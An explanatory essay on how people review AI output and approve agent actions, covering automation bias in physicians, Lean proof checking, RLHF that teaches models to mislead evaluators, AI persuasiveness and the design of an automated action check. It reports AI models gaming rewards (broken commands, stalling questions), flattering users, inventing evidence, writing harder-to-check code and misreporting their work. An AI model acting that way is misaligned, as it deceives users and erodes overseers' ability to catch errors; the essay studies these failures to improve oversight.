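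Editing AI drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that researchers developed with healthcare professionals to compare AI drafts with real replies. The researchers also analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. A hospital with such a tool could measure draft quality before the drafts reach anyone, instead of depending on busy physicians to notice errors.

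### Physicians who get wrong advice

Other experiments gave physicians advice that was sometimes wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

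| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, although they had the same image as the supposed AI. Only ten correct suggestions were enough to establish their trust, and a coding agent may behave well hundreds of times before it does something harmful.

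A course in using AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In the trial of AI-trained physicians that NEJM Clinician summarizes, those offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 14 points lower, according to the newsletter writer Patel. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the difference is the effect of flawed advice compared with sound advice, although Patel describes it as the effect of exposure to AI. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice didn't affect the rest, it lowered the scores of those who read it by about 20 points.

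For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, nearly half of them with at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. For every question, the physician then saw an AI model's answer with passages from textbooks, guidelines and case reports, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

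The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer only 31 times, or 65 percent. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it.

These physicians read the evidence and mostly followed it rather than deferring blindly, and they went wrong where it appeared to favour a wrong answer. Leaving out the passages of evidence wouldn't solve the problem, because physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time when a passage seemed to support it and 34 percent of the time when none did.

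The passages may not have caused all of this. The physicians judged the support themselves, and one who had already begun to doubt their answer might have read a passage more generously. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the passages at random, and there were only 48 cases. But the conditions for review were better than in most AI approvals. Every physician had the same description of the case as the AI, could read the sources, and had first committed to an answer, which someone approving an agent's command usually hasn't done.

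### Outputs that few people can check quickly

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is difficult to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong output. Even suspecting an error may not help much, since the physician still needs to know the right answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate misleading AI answers as neutral or poor, yet their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after reading them. Showing them the model's reasoning made no clear difference, although the estimates were very imprecise.

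Mathematics now has this problem on a much larger scale. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). They include a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Few people are qualified to judge either. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, which would be quick for a difficult proof, checking all 722 would take more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, from people who have their own research to do.

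Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. To write a proof in Lean, the author states the theorem precisely and breaks the argument into steps that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel then verifies that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the manuscript sounds or who wrote it.

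This replaces the most tedious part of a referee's work, where a tired expert is most likely to accept something without checking it carefully. It doesn't cover the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which OpenAI acknowledges could contain errors.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. Lean's natural numbers, for example, start at zero, and subtraction cannot go below it, so 3 − 5 equals 0 by definition. One can therefore prove in Lean that *a* − *b* is never negative. The proof is valid, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its ordinary sense will think a false statement has been proved. Lean's kernel will also accept a proof of a theorem that is vacuously true, for instance because its assumptions contradict one another and no object satisfies them all.

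Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, since the statement may be only a few lines long and the proof thousands. In an advanced field, though, those lines rest on definitions that only specialists understand, and each definition has to be right. Specialists must also decide whether the result is new and whether it matters, which Lean can't help with.

Software developers can use some of this. An agent that rewrites a sorting function can supply a proof that the new version always returns the same items in the right order, so the reviewer only has to confirm that this is what the program needs. But most agent tasks have no exact written statement to check against. "Tidy up the project" doesn't specify which files are worth keeping. If the developer wrote a rule that the agent may delete only files that the build can recreate, software could enforce much of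 it, which would protect the colleague's results. However, the developer would have to think of the rule before the agent started work.

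## Whether it matters that AI systems can adapt to their reviewers

A conventional medication alert follows fixed rules. When a doctor dismisses one, the software doesn't change, and the next doctor sees the same text until somebody edits the rule. Doctors also get no justification beyond that text, which is the same whether a patient has taken both drugs for ten years or has never taken either.

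AI agents differ on both points. A developer may train an agent on how users responded to its earlier work, so their approvals can influence what it proposes later. An agent can also write a new explanation for every proposal. A request to delete .tmp files might come with the sentence "These are leftovers from the build and safe to remove." The user can't tell from that sentence whether the agent checked or guessed.

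### From tired approvals to training

Mitchell and colleagues worry about a feedback loop. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly, when a rested one would have studied it and refused. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour whatever people approved, such as confident summaries and plans simplified until they are easy to skim. Reviewers examine those outputs even less closely, so the next round of approvals reflects less judgment than the last. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer wants correct actions that somebody has examined but measures only approval.

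They call this loop "potential", and the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. Anthropic's paid testers approved more of the planted commands late in a session. Companies also train on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards (the scores that training tries to raise). Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. It's unclear from the post whether those responses include answers to approval requests.

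RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes the same technique for code completion, with a crude reward based on whether the user accepts a suggestion. The editor records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass. The reward is the same whether the user reads the suggestion before pressing Tab or presses it by reflex.

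Training on such signals can produce unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its Composer model issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided a bad score. Later it asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems. But Composer was exploiting gaps in the scoring rules, not people who had stopped reading.

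A closer example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check, though it can't say how much each contributed. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it after a trial with a small group of users went well. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so that approval was unlikely to reveal the fault.

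Neither company blames tired users, and Mitchell and colleagues don't follow any agent through the whole loop. Developers are known to train on user responses, and models are known to sometimes learn the wrong thing from them, but it is still conjecture that tired approvals in particular teach agents to write requests that tire or lull people further.

### An experiment on human evaluators, and its critics

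In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder for people to catch. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

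The researchers applied this to two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because student reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often these evaluators approved wrong outputs.

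| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The students evaluating programs spent slightly longer on those written after training and ran slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students devised. The arguments about passages used invented evidence that sounded more plausible than before. If this result is right, reviewers can become less accurate even when they aren't fatigued.

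The result has since become much less convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model being trained had received only the opening of each passage, which in about 87 percent of cases was too little to determine the answer. The model that supplied the rewards had received none of the passage, so it had no way to check the answers. Training could therefore teach little except how to sound convincing.

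The critics fixed these faults for the version trained on general preferences and also switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas the original had shown no gain. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, where they had found a milder form of the problem. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as realistic because people often judge answers without reading everything, but their paper hadn't mentioned that it was missing.

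Both sides have a point about agents. A developer who approves a command without seeing the files resembles a judge who hasn't read the passage, so approvals may reward plausible commands over correct ones. But the agent can usually read the files, so it can learn to be correct, as the repaired model did. Approvals of an agent's actions come from users, and Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice. They distinguish this feedback from that of paid raters, which most RLHF uses.

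### How persuasive AI models are

Newer models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Chats in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000.

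The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than ordinary volunteers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a chat with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and one with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about equally strongly, and people's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much it actually had (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect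 correlation).

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Similar fading would help little with an approval request, because the command runs as soon as the user agrees.

People should be harder to persuade when reviewing an approval request than they were in these chats. The AI in the chats had instructions to persuade, while a coding agent normally has instructions to finish a task. The participants were judging policies, which often have no right answer, and most had nothing to lose. A developer also spends only seconds on a request, which leaves little time to read 37 claims. The study is therefore better evidence of what an agent could do to a reviewer than of what agents do now. It still gives designers a reason to keep explanations short, because a longer one may convince more people without being more accurate.

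### Why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its check

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that the agent can't sway the decision with a persuasive excuse, such as that the user had already approved something similar. It also hides the results of the agent's commands, because files and web pages may contain hostile instructions.

Anthropic also tried leaving in both the explanations and the results, and the check did worse on its set of real overreaching actions. That fits the worry about persuasion, but it doesn't show that persuasion was the cause, because Anthropic added both at once. It suspects that a shorter record is also easier to judge. A version that saw only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

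Hiding this material limits what the check can catch. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the check can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limit because hiding the material makes the check harder to manipulate.

### Whether people should see them

A user reviewing an action can use the agent's explanation in a way that the check can't, because the user knows things that aren't in the record. Suppose the agent explains that it will delete "output from last week's failed run". A developer who knows that the run succeeded will stop the deletion, but the command alone wouldn't have shown the mistake. Hiding every explanation from users would remove one of the few ways they can find out that the agent has misunderstood them.

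But explanations and supporting evidence can lead reviewers to approve mistakes, as the meal and dermatology experiments suggest. An agent may also give a false account of its own work, as in some of the file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Outsiders may try to exploit tired reviewers too, which is another reason not to judge a request by its description alone.

The sensible compromise is probably to show the facts before the agent's explanation. The screen would first show the command and a record, compiled by ordinary software, of which files it affects and who made them. Hossain's volunteers did better with a factual record of this kind. The user could then open the agent's explanation, ideally after forming a view. Software could also check some of the explanation's claims against the log. "The build created these files" is easy to verify, and a warning that two of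 them came from a colleague would help the user more than reassurance would. This arrangement takes longer, so it suits the few requests that could do serious damage.

### Lawsuits and learning

Medication alerts follow fixed rules but aren't neutral, because somebody chose the rules, possibly with lawsuits in mind. Suppose a rule raises 300 alerts for every injury it prevents, which is close to one estimate for outpatient prescriptions, and each alert takes a clinician six seconds. Clinicians then spend half an hour for each injury prevented, and the vendor pays for none of that time. If the vendor drops the rule, it saves clinicians that half hour but risks a lawsuit. Each rule looks worth keeping on its own, but together the rules produce so many alerts that clinicians learn to click through them.

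So people adapt alerts too, revising them over years in response to how a court might rule. This pressure leads to too many warnings, whereas training an AI system on approval would lead to requests that are pleasant to approve. A company that sells agents may feel both pressures. It wants its agents to interrupt users rarely, but a request that the user approved might help it argue that the user was responsible.

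Adaptation can also reduce noise. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained Tab, the part of its editor that suggests a developer's next change, on data about which suggestions users accept and reject. According to the post, the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01) and had a fifth fewer to look at. No hospital in the earlier sections cut its alerts with so little loss.

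The same reward would be dangerous for approval requests. A system that learned to show only what people accept would keep the routine requests and drop the ones that people refuse, which are the ones worth asking about. It would need to learn from whether each approval or refusal turned out to be right. Cursor's agent partly does this by tracking whether an edit is still in the code later, but a harmful edit can survive for months if nobody notices it. After one of its models flattered users, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Mitchell and colleagues would allow training on preferences if developers audited approvals against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing. Planted errors could supply that measure, and developers could, for example, exclude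 approvals from users who had recently missed several.

### A test with planted errors

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would copy an agent and train the copy further on users' approvals. Both agents would then explain the same set of actions, some of them planted errors. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to see the actions with the original agent's explanations, with the copy's explanations, or with a factual record alone. They would count how many planted errors and how many harmless actions each group refused.

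If reviewers catch more errors with the original agent's explanations than without any, the explanations are useful and reviewers should see them. If that benefit shrinks or reverses with the trained copy, training on approvals has made the explanations misleading. A copy trained only on whether its work was correct would show whether training on approvals caused the change or any further training would have. In Wen's experiment, models trained on correctness misled evaluators far less often when the models were wrong.

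A fair comparison of explanations needs identical actions, but such a test would miss another kind of adaptation. The trained agent might choose actions whose faults are harder to see, as Wen's model did when it wrote less readable programs. Researchers would also need to let both versions work freely in an isolated copy of a project, have experts find the harmful actions afterwards, and compare how many of each version's harmful actions reviewers had caught. If reviewers missed the trained version's errors even without seeing an explanation, hiding explanations would not be enough.

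The researchers could test the loop by training one copy on approvals from the start of people's sessions and another on approvals from the end. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the copy trained on late approvals would mislead reviewers more. If both copies misled reviewers equally, tiredness would matter less than the decision to train on approvals at all.
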